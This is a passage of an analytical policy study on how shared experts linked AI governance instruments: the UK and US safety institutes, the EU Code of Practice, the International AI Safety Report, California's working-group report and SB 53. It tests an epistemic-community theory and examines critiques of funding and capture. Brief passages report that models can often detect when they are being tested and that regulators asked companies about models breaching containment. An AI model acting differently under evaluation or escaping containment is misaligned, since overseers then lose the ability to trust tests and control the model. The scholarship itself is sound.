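The progress report predates the institute, so it documents Rajkumar's work only up to September 2023. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called him a co-founder of the institute. The same speaker said Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair of the Code's group on risk identification and assessment, had been at the UK institute "very early". This remark is the only evidence for Zacherl, and it is weak because it comes from a third person, in a transcript that misspells his name, and gives neither a job nor dates.

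If the remark is accurate, Zacherl would be the eleventh of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs with a role in another instrument. His group was the only one with no named link to the Report, so his experience at the institute would have given it a separate connection to UK work on testing models.

Juha Heikkilä of the AI Office, which organised the drafting of the Code, was the EU's nominee on the Report's advisory panel for the 2025 edition. Under the 2024 rules, nominees received a near-final version before publication. Since the Report's writing period overlapped with the first months of work on the Code, the AI Office could have learned what the Report would contain before it came out, even if none of the Code's drafters had worked on the Report. Heikkilä's listing gives only his name and employer. It does not show that he worked on the Code or passed anything to the people who did,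 and the Code's chairs already included the Report's Chair and lead writer.

The UK institute and the AI Office had good reasons to exchange staff. *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), described them as having overlapping mandates and several shared functions, and compared four levels of engagement between them, from collaboration to separation. Marta Ziosi, one of the eight co-authors, was a vice-chair of the Code when the brief appeared in March 2025, the same month as the Code's third draft. Her co-authorship is evidence that someone writing the Code was thinking about the UK institute's work, although she did not need a job there to do so.

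Public biographies mostly cover senior people. Technical staff could move between the AI Office and the UK institute without an announcement, so the documented cases are weak evidence of how common such moves were.

Staff who leave a safety institute may take unpublished knowledge with them. The UK institute had about 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). News Times (2026), under the same headline, reported that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. Someone who has worked there may therefore know which tests gave misleading results, how long a useful evaluation takes, or what access a company will grant. These details bear directly on a code that tells companies how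 to test their models, and a drafter without that experience would have trouble finding them out. Job moves could therefore plausibly explain how testing methods spread, but they are a poor explanation for a list of risk categories, because the names of the main risks had been public since 2023.

### Who runs the institutes now

The British institute has changed directors twice since the Code was finished, but its leaders have all been there since it began. Oliver Ilott ran the Taskforce and then the institute. In July 2025 he also became chair of the international network of safety institutes, succeeding Kelly, who had resigned from the US institute after Trump's inauguration, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. Later that year Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him at the institute, as interim director, as Transformer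 reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had led the setting up of the institute while he was the Prime Minister's AI adviser. After leaving that post in July 2024 he became an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. The FAR.AI speaker placed Ziosi at the same initiative. Two people who share an affiliation probably know each other's work, but this is much weaker evidence of a link than a job on the same text.

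UKTN also presented Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, as joining the institute, but he already worked there. According to his UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety at the Taskforce and then held several leadership posts at the institute, including deputy director of its research unit. By the end of November 2026 the institute was calling both de Zoete and Burnikell its directors on the web page for their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

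Hogarth was still chair in May 2026. Leung became vice-chair that autumn after stepping down as chief technology officer and Prime Minister's adviser at the end of September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Cabinet Office credited her with a leading role in establishing the institute. She had earlier co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, BusinessCloud reported. Markus Anderljung, another of the Code's vice-chairs, works there, but Leung left in 2020, well before any of these instruments existed.

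The American institute kept much less of its original leadership. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title. It remained within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2026 it hired a director who lasted days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

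The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it still had no permanent director on 8 November and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP anonymously that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. If they go, they will work closer to the President's staff and further from the international bodies that the institute once helped to lead.

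### Which links survived

The UK institute's link to the Report has lasted longest. The UK government has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find it a long-term international home, and the institute supplied more staff for the second edition than for the first. The link is institutional, so it doesn't depend on whether Das or Merchant changes jobs. The Code was linked to the institutes through individuals. Rajkumar and, if the FAR.AI speaker was right, Zacherl brought their experience to a drafting process that ended in July 2025.

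The United States no longer seems to have a formal link to the Report. Its nominee for the 2025 edition was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department, the institute's parent department. The 2026 edition lists 29 nominating countries, which are all of the 30 from 2025 except the United States. The list follows the word "including", so it could be incomplete, but no other country from 2025 is missing.

The British and American institutes still work together, but their cooperation is less secure than it was. In September 2026 news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The following month the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the British institute was testing the latest models and working with the US government, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to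 safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Methods developed on the same models can spread between the institutes only while both can test those models.

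## The view that shared experts formed a community and carried its framings: the California report

Shared members could have carried framings as well as testing methods from one instrument to the next. On the strongest version of this view, governments in 2023 knew little about general-purpose AI and turned to a small group of researchers who already published together and broadly agreed on what was wrong and what to do about it. Members of that group then wrote or advised on one text after another. By the time legislators and companies began to bargain, the group had already named the risks, settled on a standard description of the shortage of evidence, and narrowed the list of remedies considered sensible.

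Political scientists have a theory of how shared experts form a community and carry its framings into the reports they write. The California report is the best place to test it, because Bommasani and colleagues gave a source for almost every idea they used.

### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that field requires. Its members share four things:

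- values, which give them a reason to act
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which they work out what a policy would do
- notions of validity, meaning their own standards for weighing and accepting knowledge
- a policy enterprise, a set of practices they apply to the problem in the belief that people will be better off as a result

The combination distinguishes such a community from other groups. Economists share training but not aims, so they are a profession, though Haas allowed that a school such as the Keynesians could form a community. An interest group has common aims without common causal beliefs. Haas expected members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, to withdraw from the policy debate if contrary evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

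The mechanism starts when officials face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate, such as damage to the ozone layer, and may not know what their own government's interest is. They ask specialists, who always interpret what they know and in doing so pick out the aspects of the problem that matter. Officials then work out their interests from that description. Specialists can also narrow the choice by explaining which options would fail. Ideas, on this account, would be "sterile without carriers", and if specialists go on to take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view can outlast the original request.

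Haas acknowledged that experts supply a consensus, which need not be true, and that the distribution of power still determines how far governments follow it. Leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, although Haas thought those experts could still move policy in directions the leaders had not planned. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept had changed little since 1992 and that most studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists, often in a single case, as is true of California here.

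The origin of the California report fits both the theory and Haas's reservation about it. Governor Newsom asked for expert advice on a technical subject about which legislators were uncertain. But he asked as he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that the bill would curtail innovation, as CalMatters (2025) reported. He had therefore removed the most prominent option before the experts started work.

### How far the shared members fit the definition

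Haas suggested looking for a community among people whose names recur on delegation lists and those who draft background reports. The shared members fit this description well, but that makes them only candidates. To establish what candidates believe, he recommended reading their early publications, testimony and speeches.

Shared values are the easiest feature of a community to grant these experts, at least if the values are general. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argued that society's response was too weak for the progress that AI might make. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) studied general-purpose, or "foundation", models whose weights anyone can download, and concluded that existing research was not good enough to tell how much risk they added. Each paper has 25 authors, seven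 of whom also worked on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but only Dawn Song worked on both papers. All 49 people presumably want AI to do less harm, but so do most people who never joined any of these projects. A value that marked out a community would have to be more specific, such as giving priority to severe future harms, and the two papers differ in emphasis.

The experts have no common position on how likely the gravest harms are. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that some experts think such harms are decades away, while others think they could arise within months. The experts agree much more about information. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were feasible, and six of its eleven authors (Bommasani, Cuéllar, Gailmard, Ho, Liang and Raji) later co-wrote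 the California report. The report rests on the belief that developers know things about their models that governments and the public do not, and that narrowing this gap leads to better policy. That is a causal belief in Haas's sense, and one can hold it without having any view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Haas expected members of a community to argue, sometimes intensely, so disagreement alone does not count against one. But the experts' disagreement about how dangerous the technology is runs deeper than the arguments he expected.

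The California report and the International AI Safety Report agree in part on validity. Three California authors, Raji, Bommasani and Angelina Wang, helped to write *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), which the California report cites for the point that AI model testing lacks the rigour of established sciences. The International AI Safety Report makes a similar criticism of current tests. But the two reports treat evidence differently. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) committed to citing only high-quality sources and often declined to offer confident views. The California group counted simulations and historical cases as evidence too, on the grounds that the science was immature. They argued that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode.

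The policy enterprise is the best-documented feature, at least for the safety institutes and the EU Code. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, and for a tendency to use them harmfully, and let the results guide decisions about training and release. This is close to the work of a safety institute. At least five of the paper's 21 authors later had roles in the instruments. Bengio chaired the Report, Ben Garfinkel wrote for its 2025 edition, Markus Anderljung became a vice-chair of the Code, Paul Christiano joined the US institute, and Jade Leung joined the British one.

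*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) found similar ideas among a wider group. The survey sent 50 statements to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Almost all agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. This is evidence of a common programme among the people invited, but Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite. Two of the seven authors, Anderljung and Garfinkel, had also co-written the paper on model evaluation.

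Nobody from either author list wrote the California report, although Bengio and Anderljung reviewed its draft. Its authors had mostly worked on transparency, and their joint publications are about what companies disclose and who may check it. The shared experts therefore look like two related groups, one concerned mainly with dangerous capabilities and the other with disclosure and open models. Members of both worked on the International AI Safety Report. This falls short of the single community that the strongest version of the view requires, but ideas could still have passed from one group to the other.

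### What section 1.3 took from the International AI Safety Report

Section 1.3 ("Foundations") of the California report is the clearest case of one document's framing being used in another. In it, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they "build directly upon" the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. They called that report a high-quality attempt to forge expert consensus and relied on it for what models could and could not do, three conclusions about capabilities, and the risks. They also took its definition of AGI elsewhere in the introduction.

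The California report adopted the Report's three-part division of risks almost unchanged. Malicious use covers deliberate harms such as scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological attacks. Malfunctions are unintended harms, including false content, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread use and include job losses, market concentration, privacy violations and copyright infringement. The California report also kept the Report's distinction between harms with clear evidence, such as scams and bias, and harms for which evidence was growing but unclear, such as AI-enabled biological attacks.

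The California report reproduces the division into three groups, but the division had little influence on the rest of the report. The other sections cover lessons from history, transparency, the reporting of harmful events, and thresholds for deciding which companies a law should cover. None of them corresponds to any of the three groups, and the report explicitly leaves out the effects of AI on work, the environmental impact of data centres and the full range of misuse. Deleting the three groups would not require any change to the recommendations.

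The evidence dilemma had more effect. The California report quoted the Report's passage on it at length, then said that the gaps in the evidence "motivate our exploration" of public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of adverse events. It thus used the Report's description of a problem to argue for a set of policies.

The name "evidence dilemma" came from the Report, but the idea is older. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The effects of a technology are hard to predict while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. Anyone trained in technology policy would have recognised the problem in 2025 without a shared author to introduce it.

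The wording of the dilemma later changed. The 2025 edition warned that early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warned that early action could entrench ineffective measures, which adds the idea that a bad rule is hard to remove. Between the two editions, the California report made path dependency, the tendency of early choices to lock in later ones, one of its eight principles. Both of its lead writers then worked on the 2026 edition. They may have brought the idea with them, but the single verb "entrench" is weak evidence, and lock-in is a common idea in policy writing.

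### What the California authors added

After summarising the Report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of earlier technology, such as search engines. If an attacker can already find instructions in a library, a chatbot that repeats them adds little risk.

Three works from 2024 are cited for the idea. The earliest substantial treatment among them, a paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, set out a procedure for assessing risk. An assessor names a threat, establishes how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it, and then looks for evidence of the risk the models add. The assessor must also consider how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state any assumptions. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a shorter article in *Science*,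 presented the argument to a wider readership. The last is a report on models with widely available weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency.

These citations are less independent than they look. Bommasani, Ho, Liang and Daniel Zhang, who all co-wrote the California report, helped to write both academic papers, and Song signed the longer one. The NTIA reached its own conclusions, but it had asked for comments before publishing its report, and Bommasani was among the 23 people who signed a joint reply. The other signatories included Marietje Schaake, Helen Toner, Alondra Nelson and Garfinkel, who all had or later took on a role in the International AI Safety Report.

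All three works concern open models. The California report applies the test to foundation models in general, which makes the choice of baseline more important. In a dispute about open models, the question is what releasing the weights adds to what people can already do. Over a series of new models, the baseline moves, and if each model is compared with the one before, every increase in risk may look small even when the total increase since 2022 is large. The report's wording partly avoids this problem by referring to the level of risk that society is accustomed to "from prior technologies", but it leaves unclear when a model becomes a prior technology.

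Evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that require or help people to produce the evidence later rules will need, has two cited sources. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that holding regulation to too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They wrote that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They concluded that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they set out 15 goals for doing so. Stephen Casper had been a writer of the 2025 Report, but neither he nor his co-authors had a role in California.

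The California report's other source was a paper by its own contributors. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, has 20 authors, including all three California co-leads, both lead writers and three of the senior advisers (Ho, Liang and Song). Seven of the 20 had worked on the 2025 Report, and Scott Singer joined the 2026 edition. In effect, the people who ran the California project published its central idea both in the state's report and in a paper of their own.

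The idea gives legislatures a way to act on the evidence dilemma. Instead of choosing between acting now and waiting, lawmakers can require companies to disclose information now and use it later to decide on stricter rules. This changes the framing and makes transparency look like the natural first step, ahead of liability or licensing, which regulate conduct directly.

The table traces each idea to the sources that the California authors cited.

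| Idea | Cited source | Date | California authors with a hand in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence dilemma | International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | Bommasani and Raji as writers, Liang and Song as advisers |
| Three-part risk division | International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | The same four |
| Marginal risk | Two academic papers and the NTIA report | 2024 | Bommasani, Ho, Liang, Zhang; Song on one paper |
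| Evidence-generating policy | *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* | February 2025 | None |
| Evidence-generating policy | *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* | 2025 | Bommasani, Chayes, Cuéllar, Ho, Li, Liang, Singer, Song |
| Adverse event reporting | National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee | 2023 | Some, unnamed |

The last row is the only one in which the California authors pointed out the connection. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, had recommended a system for reporting harm caused by AI, modeled on those for medicines and aircraft. A footnote in the California report states that some of its authors had also written that recommendation. Section 1.3 has no such footnote about the International AI Safety Report, although Bommasani's name is fifth in the reference to it. The omission is not evidence of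 motive, and the names were public in both documents. But a legislator who read only the main text would have seen the International AI Safety Report as an outside authority, and would not have learned that Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, had helped to write it.

### From the March draft to the June text

The working group took comments on its March draft until 8 April 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, with academia, industry and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. The final report's summary of the comments shows that the draft already contained the main framings. Some commenters were confused by the terms "evidence-based" and "evidence-generating" policy, and others wanted a clearer definition of marginal risk, which the working group categorized as jargon. CITRIS's *Policy Lab affiliates review state’s AI working report*, a notice from a University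 of California research centre, also described evidence-based policymaking as one of the draft's subjects.

The authors listed their substantive changes section by section. None concerns the three-part division, the evidence dilemma or marginal risk. They explained terms and added material around the framings, but the framings seem to have survived the consultation intact. Other parts changed more:

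- **Introduction:** more on how state and federal policy fit together, and several paragraphs of new evidence on risk.
- **Historical cases:** more on incentives for companies, and on models that companies use internally before release.
- **Transparency:** a discussion of constitutional limits on compulsory disclosure, and of whistleblowers who are not employees.
- **Adverse events:** a stronger case for starting with a narrow definition, so that trivial reports do not hide serious ones.
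- **Thresholds:** a firmer warning against relying on computing power alone.

The new evidence on risk came largely from AI companies. Bommasani and colleagues cited Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed, and Google's notice that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. They also cited a test in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The International AI Safety Report was finished too early to include this evidence, so on the subject that was changing fastest, Bommasani and colleagues drew directly on the companies and new research.

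Some of that research came from people who would later be shared members. The California report cites a 2025 paper co-written by Marius Hobbhahn for the finding that models can often detect when someone is testing them. Its references also include a 2025 primer by Charlotte Stix, Hobbhahn and others on governing the internal use of models, a subject the authors strengthened after the draft. Stix and Hobbhahn had no role in the California report, so any influence their work had on the final text came through publication.

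### Whether the borrowing needed shared authors

Citing the International AI Safety Report proves only that the California authors had read it. They did not need a shared member to find it, because it had been public for 48 days when their draft came out. Australia's Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), a web page posted on the day the Report was published, presents it as a source for policymaking, and the California group used it that way. The three-part division had been available even longer, since the interim edition of May 2024 sorted risks in the same way.

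The same goes for evidence-generating policy. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties non-profit with no role in either report, linked to the paper by Casper and colleagues in its comments on the March draft. The historical cases are also weaker evidence than they first appear. Casper and colleagues and the California authors both used tobacco and fossil fuels, but historians had been writing about the two industries together for years, and the California authors cited that literature directly. They also explicitly said that they were not attributing the motives of oil and tobacco companies to AI developers.

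Shared authors may still have helped in ways that a citation can't show. They could have affected the choice of the Report as the foundation, since other taxonomies of AI risk were available and Stanford has its own annual AI Index. Bommasani and Raji knew how the Report's writers had worked and which passages were in dispute. They could also have sped up the drafting, because they did not have to learn a report of nearly 300 pages from scratch. Their involvement could have helped their colleagues trust it, and Song and Liang, who had advised on the Report, could have vouched for it in California. None of this would have required unpublished information.

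The timing is slight evidence against the strongest version of this view. In its update of 11 December 2024, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) planned its own literature review on capabilities and risks. The Report's writing period had just ended, and Bommasani and Raji knew roughly what it would contain. If they had already persuaded the group to build on the Report, the update could naturally have mentioned this, although they may have felt unable to discuss an unpublished text. It seems more likely that, once the Report was public, the group changed its plan or decided that the Report would serve as most of the review.

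Drafting records could settle the matter. The strongest evidence would be a version of section 1.3 from before 29 January 2025 that already contained the Report's then-unpublished wording. A dated file showing who wrote the section would also help, as would notes of a meeting where the group compared the Report with alternatives. If someone with no role in the Report proposed using it, the community explanation would be much weaker in this case. None of these records is public. The group also promised on its feedback form not to publish individual responses or attribute comments to anyone, so Bengio's comments as a reviewer are unavailable unless he releases them.

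Marginal risk is a stronger example than the evidence dilemma of experts carrying a framing into the report. It appears there as a recommendation, and four or five of the 23 authors had helped develop it. A different team might well have left it out. But these experts brought it from their own academic papers, not from another of the six instruments, and governments hire experts to contribute their own work in this way. Haas's theory covers this movement from research into policy well, and his case studies are mostly about it. The claim that shared members transmitted framings between instruments needs further evidence.

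### Which recommendations reached SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anything SB 53 shares with SB 1047 could have come from the earlier bill rather than from the working group.

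| Recommendation in the California report | In SB 53 (2025) | In SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and test results | Yes | Yes, in part |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, for employees working on safety risks | Yes, including contractors |
| Report adverse events | Yes, with a narrow definition of serious incidents | Yes |
| Let the public report as well as developers | Yes | No |
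| Independent evaluation | Only disclosure of any outside evaluators' role | Yes, annual audits |
| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | No | No |
| Avoid thresholds based on company size | No, revenue decides who has the heaviest duties | No direct equivalent |
| Keep thresholds up to date | Partly, through an annual review | Yes |

The incident-reporting rules come closest to the report's advice. The working group had recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from others. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and members of the public can report them too. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The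 working group had expanded its coverage of internal use between March and June.

SB 53 requires much less independent checking than the report recommended. The working group, whose slogan was "trust but verify", wanted third-party evaluation and legal protection for the researchers who carry it out. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits, but the legislature removed them. Companies must describe any use they made of outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any. The law also uses revenue in setting its scope, although the working group had advised against customary measures of company size.

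Wiener's bill already had whistleblower protections in February 2025, before the working group published its draft, so they can't have come from the report. He added the main transparency duties in July, three weeks after the final report, and presented them as following its recommendations. It is reasonable to credit the report with some influence on these duties, if only by making them easier to propose. The ideas were already familiar, since SB 1047 had also required companies to write and publish safety plans.

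The framings fared differently from the recommendations. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk and doesn't use the three-part risk division. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes something like marginal risk, because it excludes harm from information that people could get in substantially similar form from sources other than a foundation model. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion in 2024, before the working group existed, so the resemblance to the 2024 papers isn't good evidence that the shared experts carried the idea into the statute. Legislators had already accepted the point, and could have got it from the academic debate on open models, companies lobbying against the bill or their own thinking about libraries and search engines.

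## The view that the overlap reflects a narrow and sponsored circle

Critics can accept that the shared experts form a community and still object to it. They argue that governments took advice from a small circle whose members learned the subject from one another and depended on the same few donors, so agreement among the texts proves little. Journalists and campaigners often present several complaints as one. Some critics object to how the field decides what counts as knowledge, others to where its money comes from, and others to the companies that would gain from regulation or are too close to the regulators. Two of these complaints are in tension, since one is that safety advocates steer governments and the other is that AI companies do.

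### A field that teaches itself

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and co-authors studied how the field recruits people and produces knowledge. They traced its central ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. In their view, people drawn to these ideas and to the study of risks that threaten humanity's survival had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", meaning a group with clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Haas's stricter definition also requires recognised expertise and a policy enterprise.

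They examined four sites where the community forms and works:

- web forums and career advising
- forecasting of AI progress
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and co-authors found that recruitment and research reinforce each other. They open with the example of a computer science student who joins a discussion group, reads the forums, decides to work on reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models, while still reading safety papers that circulate on the same forums. As such people spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, the community continues to be heard in public debate. Ahmed and co-authors also reviewed published criticism of the field and concluded that the field had remained influential despite it.

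None of the four sites is a government body, and the study came out before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, so it can't show who shaped that text. It does raise the question of whether the shared members entered the field through these forums and career services. Several plainly took other routes, including Marietje Schaake, who came from the European Parliament, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who came from law. For many of the others, public biographies can't show this, because reading a forum leaves no record. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study and presents this culture as the force behind much of today's research and policymaking. The claim about policymaking goes further than evidence from the four sites can support.

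Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the milder complaint that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and, in leaving academia's baggage behind, perhaps lost some of its strengths. One such strength is outside checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping capable AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations substantively.

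The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded it alone ahead of a larger study. He also said that mainstream AI research has too little independent verification, so the gap may not be specific to safety work. But if the research behind the International AI Safety Report was poorly checked, the Report would be weaker regardless of who wrote it.

### Philanthropic money

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Politico raised the concern that fellows who put catastrophe at the top of the agenda could crowd out other worries. It also raised a concern about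 commercial benefit, because the funder had ties to leading AI companies. Fortune (2023) named OpenAI and Anthropic among those companies and relayed critics' fear that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress.

Politico's story was about staff in Washington, not the writers and advisers on the six instruments. The money reaches the instruments indirectly. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a blog post about the Politico story, cites two Open Philanthropy grants to the think tank RAND, $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on potential risks from advanced AI and $10 million the next month for biosecurity. RAND was later one of 30 civil society reviewers of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which was also reviewed by 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

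A documented funding link connects the donor to RAND, which commented on the text. To show influence, a critic would also need evidence that the grant prompted a RAND comment and that the comment changed the Report's wording. RAND's comments are not public.

### Rules that would suit the largest companies

Some investors and US officials focus on who benefits from AI regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that the campaign for it resembled Prohibition, which sincere reformers had wanted and bootleggers had profited from. In his comparison, the bootleggers are large AI companies that would welcome rules their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of stoking fear to capture its regulators. Andreessen's version is easier to test because it depends only on what the rules do, not on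 whether any expert is insincere.

The rules most closely connected to these experts mostly don't keep newcomers out. The EU Code's safety chapter and the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to the most advanced or largest developers, so the recurring costs fall mainly on incumbents. A growing company could still find them a burden as it crosses the threshold. Neither text requires a licence to train a model, which would be a much more effective barrier to newcomers.

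The California working group's advice gives Andreessen's argument a little more support. The group recommended against thresholds based on company size, and if legislators had agreed, small developers of powerful models could have faced the same duties as large ones. But the group gave its reasons openly and legislators overrode it, so the experts had less control here than his argument implies.

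### Companies too close to the regulators

Some civil society groups fear the opposite kind of capture, by industry. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the European Commission, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wrote that AI providers had spent years setting up think tanks and capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly. They didn't think the Commission could manage conflicts of interest on the EU panel, and wanted it to exclude conflicted experts. If too few others could be found, they wanted the conflicted experts sent to the AI Act's advisory forum, a separate body for stakeholders.

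They also argued that if a panel is not objectively impartial, a company can challenge the decisions that rest on its advice, as had just happened in a pharmaceuticals case before the EU's highest court. On this reasoning, even a harmless conflict of interest could help a company escape enforcement.

In the spring of 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, made a related complaint that model providers had enjoyed privileged access to the drafting of the Code. The providers had separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them a chance to argue their case, much as a reviewer's role does. Whether their arguments succeeded depends on what changed between drafts.

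Some of the experts ICCL regarded with suspicion were the kind that others most wanted on the panel. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that the panel needed people from universities and think tanks who had tested models outside the leading companies and had a record of scrutinising industry claims, and that this experience should come before national quotas. Both sides wanted independence from AI companies, but they disagreed about whether think tanks and outside testers have it, since testers need companies to give them access to models.

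Early signs suggest that the EU panel isn't shielding the industry. In November 2026, the European Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that members had contributed questions to its requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had asked the companies about every instance in which their models had breached containment, and what they had changed afterwards.

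Other advisory posts have looser rules. Four days after the panel was appointed, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported objections to the Commission's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as an adviser on industrial uses of AI. The panel's conflict rules don't apply to that role.

### Who employs the authors

Employers are easier to count than donors. The employer counts from the lists in Bommasani and colleagues and in the 2026 International AI Safety Report are very different.

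| | California authors | Report writers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 33 |
| Main employers listed | 3 | 28 |
| Most from one employer | 14 (Stanford) | 2 (Stanford, Oxford and Forethought) |
| Universities and academic research institutes | 19 | 18 |
| Think tanks and other research organisations | 4 | 12 |
| Government research agencies | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 0 | 2 |
| Companies developing frontier models | 0 | 0 |

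The California list is narrow because, as Bommasani and colleagues explained, the three co-leads whom the governor had asked drew on scholars from their own institutions. This explains why no authors came from elsewhere, but not Stanford's share, since an even split would have given each institution about eight authors. Stanford supplied ten of the 13 people in the writing and editing group, Berkeley two and Carnegie one. The choice of reviewers only partly corrected this imbalance. Of the 24 people who reviewed the draft, ten came from Berkeley and one from Stanford, and the other 13 included people from Harvard, Princeton and New York University.

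Fourteen authors from one university can think alike even if they have no donor in common. Many of them had published together on transparency and open models, and transparency became the report's main remedy. A group made up mostly of consumer lawyers or trade unionists might have chosen a different one. This is a good example of the narrowness critics describe, but it has nothing to do with effective altruism or Open Philanthropy.

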